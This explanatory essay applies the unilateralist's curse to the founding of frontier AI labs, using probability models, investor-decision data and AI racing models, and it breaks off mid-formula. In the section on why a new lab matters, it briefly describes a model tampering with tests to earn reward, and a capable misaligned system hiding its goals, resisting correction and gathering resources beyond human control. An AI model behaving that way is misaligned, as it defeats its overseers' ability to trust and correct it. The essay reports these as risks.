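# The unilateralist's curse and the founding of frontier AI labs

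## What the unilateralist's curse is, and what founding a lab involves

Several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) were founded by a few people who believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but that they would build it more safely than others would. They needed nobody's permission to start. The unilateralist's curse concerns decisions like these. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, the step tends to happen more often than it should, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

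The founders put these beliefs in writing. OpenAI (2015), which later made ChatGPT, wrote in its founding statement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and that it would be important to have a leading institution willing to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they did so because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and doubted that this would go well. In January 2026 the company published a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave. Business Today (2026) quoted the passage in which Anthropic describes AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history, "yet we are developing this very technology ourselves".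 The company argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one firm builds it, so it is better to have careful developers at the front.

Companies have commercial reasons to sound responsible, so a sceptic will doubt some of these statements. But the argument from the curse applies even to founders who are completely sincere.

### Rabbits, auctions and honest mistakes

In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although plenty of people could have released some. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released a dozen or two that he had shipped from England. He thought they would provide a touch of home and something to hunt, and reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied, spread to the land of people who had released none, ruined large areas of farmland and became the country's most hated pest.

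In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg present Austin's story as an example of the problem they named. The three Oxford researchers had circulated the argument as a working paper in 2013. The argument starts from what they call a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can undertake an initiative regardless of what the others think of it. The initiative's true value is its net contribution to the common good, which is the same whoever undertakes it. Nobody can observe this value, so each person estimates it, some too high and some too low, and acts if their own estimate is positive.

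If the initiative is harmful, most of the group will probably see that and hold back. But it will still go ahead if just one person overestimates its value by enough, and the more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them will. A good initiative, by contrast, will usually go ahead even if one or two people are too cautious, because someone else will act. So the errors do not cancel out, and over many such situations too many initiatives go ahead.

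The rabbits are an imperfect example because Austin wanted something to hunt rather than to serve the common good, and Bostrom and colleagues do not show that his neighbours had considered a release and rejected it. One of their invented cases fits better. Twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and sprays, lowering the global temperature by almost a degree for all of them.

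The same mechanism occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Suppose several oil companies bid for a tract whose reserves nobody can measure exactly. Each makes its own estimate, and the highest bidder wins. If the estimates are about right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, and more so when there are more bidders. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the two curses by motive, since the bidder wants a good deal for herself while the unilateralist wants to do good. An overconfident bidder also loses her own money, which gives her a strong reason to learn from the mistake, whereas the harm from Austin's mistake fell on other people across Australia.

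In the model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants only the common good, and their errors lean no more towards optimism than towards pessimism. Such a group would still do too much, because its members make honest mistakes and each can act alone. The word "curse" therefore doesn't imply greed or wishful thinking.

The unilateralist's curse is consistent with the familiar finding that groups judge better than individuals. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, a group's pooled judgment becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided its members do better than chance and their errors are independent. But the highest estimate in a larger group also tends to be further above the truth. A vote follows an estimate near the middle of the range, whereas the highest estimate determines whether someone acts when any member can go ahead alone.

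The problem is worst when nobody can undo the step, but a reversible step can still do damage before anyone notices, and effort can be wasted reversing it. Founding a lab is partly reversible. Its owners can close it, but they can't take back the techniques it has published or the training it has given researchers.

The reverse problem, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling, arises when a project needs everyone's cooperation. Any one member can block it, so the most pessimistic person decides. Their examples are the veto in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would be open to the same problem if it required all of them.

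Under their proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should act alone or block alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse. They suggest several ways to do this, including pooling information and holding a vote.

### What a frontier lab is and what it needs

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, or was founded to do so. Many companies now fit the second part of this definition. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes a generation of "neolabs" launched within the past two years, many by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some have yet to release a model.

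Training a model means running huge amounts of data or practice tasks through a program with billions of numbers, and adjusting those numbers until the program performs well. This takes researchers who know how to do it, large numbers of specialised chips and the money to pay for both. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, training one frontier-sized model cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025 and could soon approach $1 billion. A lab also needs data, and backers who will tolerate years of losses.

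A new lab can have a small staff. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, has around 50 people and has raised about $8 billion, according to *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, FutureSearch's set of forecasts for six new labs. Most of that money comes from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose $5 billion stake Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*. Computing power, which the industry measures by the electricity it draws, is the harder constraint. FutureSearch's median forecast for Thinking Machines, the best-supplied of the six, is 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is building towards ten gigawatts.

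A founder does need some people's permission, including that of investors and a supplier of chips. But most investors don't have to agree, because a few willing ones are enough. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, reports that his company Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion within months of its launch, and that more investors wanted to join than it had room for. Over 200 individuals took part, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could be catastrophic. Investors do limit who can start a lab, but they mostly consider whether a company will succeed rather than whether the world is better off with it.

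A famous researcher can found a lab in a summer but may never catch up with the leading labs. FutureSearch's median date for Safe Superintelligence's first frontier model is April 2031, with a range from late 2027 to 2039. For Discovery Loop, the median is January 2038 and the range extends to never. Ranges this wide make the dates little better than guesses, but their order is plausible.

### Why a new lab matters to people who never use it

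An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen through reinforcement learning, a training method in which, as Kahn explains it, a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward the trainer sets. The reward is a stand-in for what the trainer wants, and a model can sometimes earn it without doing what the trainer wants. For example, a model that earns reward whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

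In a coding assistant, that is a nuisance. The fear is that a much more capable system with the wrong goals would hide them, resist correction, and gather money and computing power until people could no longer stop it. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely this is. If it did happen, the harm would spread beyond the company's customers. Each additional frontier lab is one more organisation that could build such a system or work out how to avoid building one. Much of the disagreement about founding labs is over how to weigh these two possibilities.

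A new lab can also change how existing labs behave. People who study AI policy use the term "race dynamics" for the pressure on competing labs to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. If a lab tests a model for three more months, its competitors have three more months to gain on it. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each might still have reason not to go first. This pressure also affects labs that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence says its business model insulates it from short-term commercial pressure, but the same statement promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

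Some people in the industry think competitive pressure is already doing damage. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic that September and accused AI companies of rushing recklessly towards models that can improve themselves. The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. Race dynamics would lead one to expect this change, because a promise to stop is harder to keep when competitors will carry on. But Anthropic may have had unrelated reasons for removing the pledge, and Coxon's resignation reflects only one person's judgment.

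Fear of a rival has led a careful person to act alone before. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. After the war began, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, triggered Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues are reluctant to say that he was wrong to speak. But he spoke because of a belief about what somebody else was doing, and he came to think that belief was mistaken. A founder who reasons that worse people will build AI first relies on the same kind of belief.

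### The main foundings

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, by Kahn's account the first company to make human-level or better AI its primary mission.
- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit, with $1 billion in commitments.
- **2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.
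- **2023:** Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI at its start, founded xAI.
- **June 2024:** Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy launched Safe Superintelligence, as Hetzner (2024) reported.
- **Early 2026:** David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, launched Ineffable Intelligence in London, using a company incorporated the previous November.
- **August 2026:** Jeff Dean and three other former Google researchers founded Discovery Loop, though FutureSearch doubts that it will train frontier models of its own.

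Sutskever and Musk each appear twice in the list. Anthropic came out of OpenAI after what Axios describes as disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models, so in that case at least, a dispute about caution led to a second lab. The list leaves out people who could have started a lab but considered it and decided against it. Whether the curse applies depends on them as much as on the founders, but they are much harder to count.

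People hold three views on these foundings. The first is that starting another frontier lab is a clear case of the curse, and that would-be founders should usually hold back. The second is that powerful AI is coming anyway and a more careful lab makes the outcome better. The third is that the curse is the wrong model, because would-be founders are not separately estimating the value of the same act.

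## How the chance of a founding rises with the number of possible founders

The view that starting another lab is a case of the curse rests on a short probability calculation, which Bostrom and colleagues published in 2016 for initiatives of any kind. The calculation applies directly to labs if all that matters is whether anyone founds one, but it needs some changes if the number of labs matters too.

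### The formula

Suppose that N people could each found a lab whose true value to the world is V*. Each person estimates that value as V* plus an error, d, and a positive d makes the lab look better than it is. The errors are independent. Everyone whose estimate is above zero founds one.

Take a harmful lab, so that V* is negative. A person founds it only if their error outweighs the harm, which means that d has to be greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. Each person then holds back with probability F(−V*) and goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The world avoids the lab only if all N people hold back. Because the errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is what remains:

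P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In their worked example, Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. They set V* at −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One person working alone would found the lab about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 49.9% (Bostrom and colleagues put it above 50%). It rises to 82% with ten people and 97% with twenty. Each person is right 84% of the time, regardless of the size of the group.

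If the lab would be good, with V* at +1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly holding back, but the lab goes unfounded only if everyone makes that mistake. With four people this happens about once in 1,600 cases, and with twenty it almost never happens. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, in its working-paper version (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), expresses the imbalance as an expected value, which is V* multiplied by the chance that someone acts. With five people, the good lab has an expected value of almost exactly 1, the same as if they all knew the truth. The harmful lab has an expected value of −0.58, compared with 0 for a fully informed group.

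The same working paper proves that P approaches 1 as N grows. The chance that nobody founds the lab is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, which approaches zero if F(−V*) is less than 1. The only exception is when the harm exceeds the largest possible error, so that nobody could make a big enough mistake to found the lab. P still rises with N when people tend to be pessimistic. If all twenty people underestimated the lab's value by one unit on average, somebody would still found it 37% of the time.

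In the formula, the size of the harm matters only relative to the spread of the errors. If the spread doubles while the harm stays the same, one person alone goes wrong 31% of the time and a group of four goes wrong 77% of the time. A wider spread is a reason to worry more about AI than about an ordinary business. Armstrong (2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*) points out that there is little data on small chances of extreme harm, so conclusions depend heavily on which model a person uses. He expects people using different models to reach very different views, which would make the curse worse.

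Adding possible founders also raises the chance of a founding by a larger factor when the lab is worse. Going from one possible founder to twenty multiplies the chance by six at V* = −1, by sixteen at V* = −2 (from 2.3% to 37%), and by nearly twenty at V* = −3 (from 0.13% to 2.7%). One sensible person will almost always recognise a terrible idea, but in a large group it is much more likely that at least one member won't.

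All these figures assume that people act on their own estimates alone. A more careful founder would ask why nobody else had gone ahead and would demand a higher estimate before acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows in a model that when everyone reasons this way, the chance of a harmful act need not approach certainty, however large the group. In experiments, people fall somewhere between the two. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight studies with 1,518 participants, using scenarios for professionals, including AI researchers, and economic games for members of the public. Participants generally acted alone too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. People founding a lab know the stakes are high, and perhaps only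 a few are able to found one. The 97% for twenty people is therefore better read as the result of everyone acting on their own estimate than as a forecast.

### Counting labs instead of asking whether there is one

Bostrom and colleagues calculate only the chance that at least one person acts. That is enough when the act is publishing a secret, since a second person who publishes it changes very little, but a second lab can change a great deal. The calculations from here on extend their published model to cover the number of labs, shared errors, investors and the order of foundings.

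The expected number of harmful labs is N times p. For twenty people at V* = −1, it is 20 × 0.159, or about 3.2, and the chance of getting at least two labs is 85%. Doubling the number of possible founders to forty raises the chance of at least one lab only from 97% to 99.9%, but it doubles the expected number to 6.3. Having more possible founders therefore adds little harm if the first lab does all the damage, but a lot if each lab adds to the danger.

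Counting labs also weakens part of the case for the curse. Suppose that every lab added the same value to the world, regardless of how many already existed. About three of the twenty people would then choose wrongly, either by founding a lab when that value was negative or by holding back when it was positive, and the world would lose as much from the excess caution as from the excess optimism. There would be no curse in the strict sense, because the twenty decisions would be separate, each with a 16% chance of being wrong.

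The imbalance returns if the benefits of additional labs diminish faster than the harms. For example, one careful lab near the frontier may be enough to demonstrate good practices, so a fifth would demonstrate nothing new, but each of the five would give its competitors another reason to hurry. Little would then be lost if a cautious founder held back, because someone else would supply the benefit, but an optimistic founder who went ahead would add to the harm whatever the others did. The argument depends more on whether labs are really like this than on whether N is ten or twenty.

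The number of labs founded doesn't show whether founding them was a mistake. The model predicts about three foundings if twenty people could have founded a lab and its true value, V*, was −1. It also predicts about three if six people could have and V* was zero, or if four could have and V* was about +0.7. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know how many people held back, and why.

### When possible founders make the same mistake

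The assumption that possible founders make their errors independently is doubtful, because they have read the same books, worked in the same few companies and asked the same investors for money. If one overrates the value of a careful lab, the others may well do so for the same reason.

A simple way to include this is to split each person's error into a shared part, which is identical for everyone, and a private part. If each accounts for half of the variance, the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5. Once the shared part is fixed, the private parts are independent and the original formula works. Averaging over all the values that the shared part could take gives the overall chance. For twenty people at V* = −1 the calculation is

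P = 1 − ∫ φ(z) Φ(√2 − z)^20 dz

where z is the shared part, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, φ is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ is the bell curve's version of F. The answer is about 65%, compared with 97% for independent errors.

| Possible founders | Chance of at least one lab, independent errors | Chance of at least one lab, errors correlated at 0.5 | Expected number of labs in either case |
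|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 50% | 37% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 3.2 |

Twenty people with correlated errors are about as likely to found at least one lab as six or seven people with independent errors. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of labs, because each person still has a 16% chance of going ahead, but it makes the foundings cluster. In about a third of cases nobody founds a lab, and in the rest there are nearly five on average. If each additional lab makes a race worse, the steadier number of labs under independent errors might be better.

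The correlation between real founders' errors is unknown, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But some evidence suggests that people favour those who resemble them. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied a large American startup accelerator's confidential records, which covered over 7,000 applicants and more than 18,500 scores. In the first round, judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling scored the same startup 8% to 11% higher than other judges did. Their scores also predicted the startup's performance less well, which suggests bias rather than inside knowledge. These judges were assessing commercial prospects, and people assessing the danger of a lab might behave differently. But a researcher who asks old colleagues whether to start a lab should still expect some of the same favouritism.

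The community that produces frontier AI labs is small. According to Axios, the backers of Worktrace AI, a startup led by a former OpenAI product manager, include the head of ChatGPT, OpenAI's strategy chief and its former technology chief, Mira Murati. Worktrace automates business operations and isn't a frontier lab, but its investors come from this community.

Shared errors also make voting a weaker remedy. With independent errors, a majority of twenty people would approve the harmful lab less than once in 10,000 votes. With a correlation of 0.5, even an enormous electorate would approve it about 8% of the time, because adding voters cancels out their private errors but not the shared error, which sometimes makes the lab look good to most of them. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias provided that people's biases are at least partly independent. A founder who polls only like-minded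 friends may therefore become more confident without becoming better informed.

### Whether investors and co-founders filter out the optimists

Every co-founder or investor who has to agree is another chance for someone to spot the mistake.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz worked out the basic arithmetic in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), long before anyone named the unilateralist's curse. They compared an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must. If each approves with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) in the first and p² in the second. For the harmful lab, where p is 16%, the chance of founding is 29% when either person can approve and 2.5% when both must. For the good lab, where p is 84%, the chances are 97% and 71%. Requiring both approvals blocks most of the harmful labs, but also nearly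 three in ten of the good ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that the requirement is worthwhile when bad projects are common, or when the damage they do is large compared with what good projects contribute.

They also consider many separate chains of approval, a rough picture of a market economy. If there are m chains, each with n people who must all agree, and each person agrees with probability p, the chance that at least one chain approves is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m. With twenty teams, each made up of a founder, a co-founder and an investor who judge the lab independently and must all agree, the harmful lab goes ahead 8% of the time, compared with 16% when one person decides alone. The good lab is still almost certain to happen, because only one of the twenty teams has to approve it. In principle, then, ordinary business arrangements could overcome the curse without requiring founders to defer to anyone.

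This check works only if a founder can ask just one potential co-founder and one investor, and real founders can keep asking. If a founder can approach ten colleagues who judge independently, the chance that at least one overestimates the harmful lab enough to join is 82%. A correlation of 0.5 between the founder's judgment and a colleague's would raise the chance that a randomly chosen colleague shares the founder's mistake from 16% to 39%. Founders don't choose at random, and one who picks a co-founder because they already agree about AI gets an even weaker check.

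Investors are easier to shop around for. Suppose there are twenty possible founders and twenty investors, and any founder may approach any investor. A harmful lab needs at least one optimist in each group. Each group has a 97% chance of containing one, so the chance that both do is about 94%. If the lab needs three willing investors out of the twenty, the chance falls to 62%. If it still needs three but there are fifty to ask, the chance rises to 96%. Requiring broad support therefore helps, but how much depends on the number of investors a founder needs compared with the number available.

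Many investment firms also let their most enthusiastic partner decide. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 35 of the largest American venture capital firms. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% let a single partner go ahead regardless of what the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed it. The average committee had about ten partners. If those partners judged the lab's value to the world by the rule in the formula, a firm that needs only one partner in favor would approve the harmful lab 82% of the time.

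The firms do this deliberately, to "catch outliers", as they told Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (*Catching outliers*). An investor can lose only the money it puts in, while one enormous success can pay for many failures, and companies that succeed on that scale often look flawed to most of a committee at first. In an illustrative calculation for a fund with five partners and 25 investments, Malenko and colleagues put the chance of at least one tenfold return at 56% under the champion rule and 20% under majority voting. Fitzgerald and Ray likewise found that consensus picked better startups on average, but that a single champion might be better at finding the exceptional ones. This may be a good trade for the investor, but a dangerous lab could do the public far more harm than its investors stand to lose, and the champion rule does not account for that harm.

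An investor who sees the danger clearly may still invest for the profits. If profits are unrelated to V*, investors turn away some labs, but they reject harmful labs at no higher a rate than good ones.

Recent fundraising suggests that prominent researchers rarely have trouble finding a few enthusiasts:

- **Discovery Loop:** Dean names Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures as the leaders of its $1.2 billion round. Alphabet, the parent of his former employer Google, also invested. BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) describes this as seed funding.
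- **Noeri:** This lab, founded by Stanford professors, launched in November 2026 with $110 million from backers including Menlo and Nvidia, according to Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*.
- **Emulate:** Former Google DeepMind researchers were in talks in September 2026 to raise up to $700 million, as reported by Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.
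- **An unnamed drug-discovery company:** An OpenAI researcher was negotiating for $200 million before the company had a name or a product, according to Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*. It isn't a frontier lab, but it shows how far a reputation can go.

Researchers who failed to raise money rarely make the news, so we can't tell from these cases what share of founders succeed. But some investors will commit very large sums at the start, and the same investors recur. Lightspeed invested in Discovery Loop and was in talks to help lead Emulate's round, while Nvidia has backed both Noeri and Safe Superintelligence. If investors' errors correlate, asking more of them raises the chance of getting funded by less than the calculation with fifty investors implies, but the leading investors will also fund several labs at once when they are collectively too optimistic.

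Investors apply a stricter filter in later rounds. In the survey by Malenko and colleagues, only 20% of firms used the champion rule for the next stage after seed, and fewer did so for growth-stage companies. A lab that needs billions more for computing power will have to persuade more people. That may well keep some labs from reaching the frontier, but by then they will have hired researchers, published techniques and perhaps alarmed their competitors.

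Armstrong makes the best case for relying on later checks. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch the dangers. Similarly, a society can benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless. He makes exceptions for extreme risks, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he thought future AI would fall under all three. But by his reasoning, a mistaken founding would matter much less if a regulator could reliably stop a dangerous model after a lab had built it.

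### When one founding changes the next

In the calculation so far, everyone decides once, at the same time, about a lab of fixed value. But people actually decide over many years, and those who hold back can reconsider. If four people each form a new, independent opinion every year for five years, there are twenty chances for somebody to be too optimistic, and the chance of a harmful founding rises from 50% to 97%. The true figure would be lower, because most people's opinions this year resemble their opinions last year.

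Existing labs also change the value of founding another. Suppose the first lab does 1 unit of harm, the second does half a unit because a race has already begun, and the third does a quarter. The chance that a given person wrongly founds the next lab rises from 16% to 31% and then to 40%, because a smaller error is enough to make founding it look worthwhile. Each later founder can truthfully say that one more lab makes little difference, but the three labs together do 1.75 units of harm.

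Each new lab could instead add more danger to the race than the last one did. If the harm from the next lab grew from 1 unit to 1.5 and then to 2, the chance that at least one of twenty people would found it would fall from 97% to 75% and then to 37%. People would stop founding labs sooner, but the labs already founded would have done more damage.

The value of founding a lab can even change sign once another lab exists. If a first lab makes the world 1 unit worse off and a more careful competitor would then recover half a unit, the second founder is right to go ahead, but the world is still half a unit worse off than if nobody had started. A good decision by the second founder therefore doesn't show that the first founder was right.

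Later founders also see a lopsided record, because new labs are announced, often with a large sum of money, while people who consider founding one and stay in their jobs announce nothing. A potential founder who sees only the three people who went ahead may become more confident, even if fifteen other capable people considered the idea and rejected it. Knowing about those fifteen would give the founder a good reason to doubt their own estimate.

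Finally, labs create new possible founders. Axios lists five companies led by former OpenAI staff. People leave a frontier lab with the skills and reputation that investors look for, so N grows with each founding. A first founder who counts only the direct effects of their own lab leaves out the labs their employees later start and the competitors founded in response to those labs.

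## The case against founding another lab

People can oppose founding another frontier lab because of its effect on everyone else, even if they don't think its founders are reckless. They argue that a new lab adds a competitor, attracts money and researchers who might have stayed out of the race, and becomes one more party to any agreement to slow down. OpenAI has expressed part of this worry in its charter. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter's concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic, described a race between that company and OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left.

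The founders' confidence is weak evidence against this view. Suppose again that there are twenty possible founders and the lab would do one unit of harm. The highest of their twenty estimates is on average about 1.9 units above the truth, so the most optimistic person expects the lab to do 0.9 units of good. An outsider who hears only that one of the twenty has gone ahead learns almost nothing, because somebody nearly always does, whether the lab is good or harmful. The opinion of one person picked at random would be much more informative, since each is right 84% of the time. A founder may know something that the other nineteen don't, such as a new safety method, but then the evidence is the method rather than the founder's confidence, and the founder can show it to the others.

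### How an added lab raises the risk

A lab that is ahead can use its lead to test a model for longer, or to repair one that behaves badly, and still be first. Another competitor tends to shorten that lead. If labs' positions fall at random within a twelve-month range, the leader of two labs is on average four months ahead of the runner-up, while the leader of five is two months ahead. Real leads are already short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He considered a delay of six weeks very substantial.

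How much the lost time matters depends on what researchers could have done with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a common argument for racing, which is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing the frontier also slows their work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts a version of this argument for the past. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a new lab that shortens leads today does more damage than one that did so in 2021.

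A more crowded field also weakens each lab's reason to be careful. A cautious lab bears the full commercial cost of its delay, but all its competitors share the benefit of the reduced danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this the hazard externality. If equal labs would all lose everything in a catastrophe, each lab has half of the industry's total stake to protect when there are two labs, and a sixth when there are six. These stakes exclude the public's losses.

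Each additional lab also makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. If each lab had a 90% chance of signing and decided independently, three labs would all sign 73% of the time and six labs 53% of the time. Even two labs can disagree about who should decide. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development and that it would help build the systems for doing so. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September, but Gan points out that it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

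Labs that sign an agreement also have to trust each other afterwards, and a new lab gives them one more competitor to watch. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Because the firms can't monitor one another perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first.

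Finally, each founding sets a precedent. Anyone who distrusts the existing labs can sincerely promise to be more careful than they are. A lab founded on that promise shows investors that such a promise can attract money and staff. It also becomes another lab that the next founder can distrust.

### The racing model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the tradeoff between safety and speed mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. It also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

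The maximum, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 5, the best possible team's lead over the worst is five times what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, so differences in precautions decide the race.

The teams may also differ in how much they mind losing. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

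Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team minds a rival's success by e. The gain is therefore εse/µ. The cost is the added danger, ε, multiplied by the 1/n chance that this team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

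s = µ/(en)

With n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its precautions are less likely to matter.

Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two with an enmity of 1. A new team would not raise the risk if its arrival lowered enmity among all the teams in proportion. But people who found a lab because they distrust the existing ones will probably mind a great deal if a rival wins.

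If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The chance of disaster is then

1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is less than en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if it is not.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up has no incentive to compete by taking even greater risks. Closer races are therefore more dangerous, and extra teams tend to make races closer. The table applies the formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

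| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk in only one of these comparisons, the one where skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four competitors than against one. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is about 5% with either number of teams. So the exception covers races that were already fairly safe. Frontier labs can also test the models their competitors sell, which puts them closer to the bottom row, although labs may keep stronger models private.

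Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the best way to change the number of teams is to encourage mergers, and that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations. A group that leaves a lab to start another is dividing a team. But the model gives every team the same enmity, so it cannot represent a founder who claims to be different. It also doesn't allow the teams to agree to stop.

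### What later models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed. A new lab could therefore raise existential risk even if it took all its money and researchers from existing labs.

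Once there are more than a critical number of AI firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A would-be founder can reason the same way, so people who fear AI could each have a good private reason to build it. In the model, a publicly funded entrant that put safety first could lead private firms to slow down, but only if they believed it would be cautious.

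Gan's model puts numbers on each additional lab. It covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

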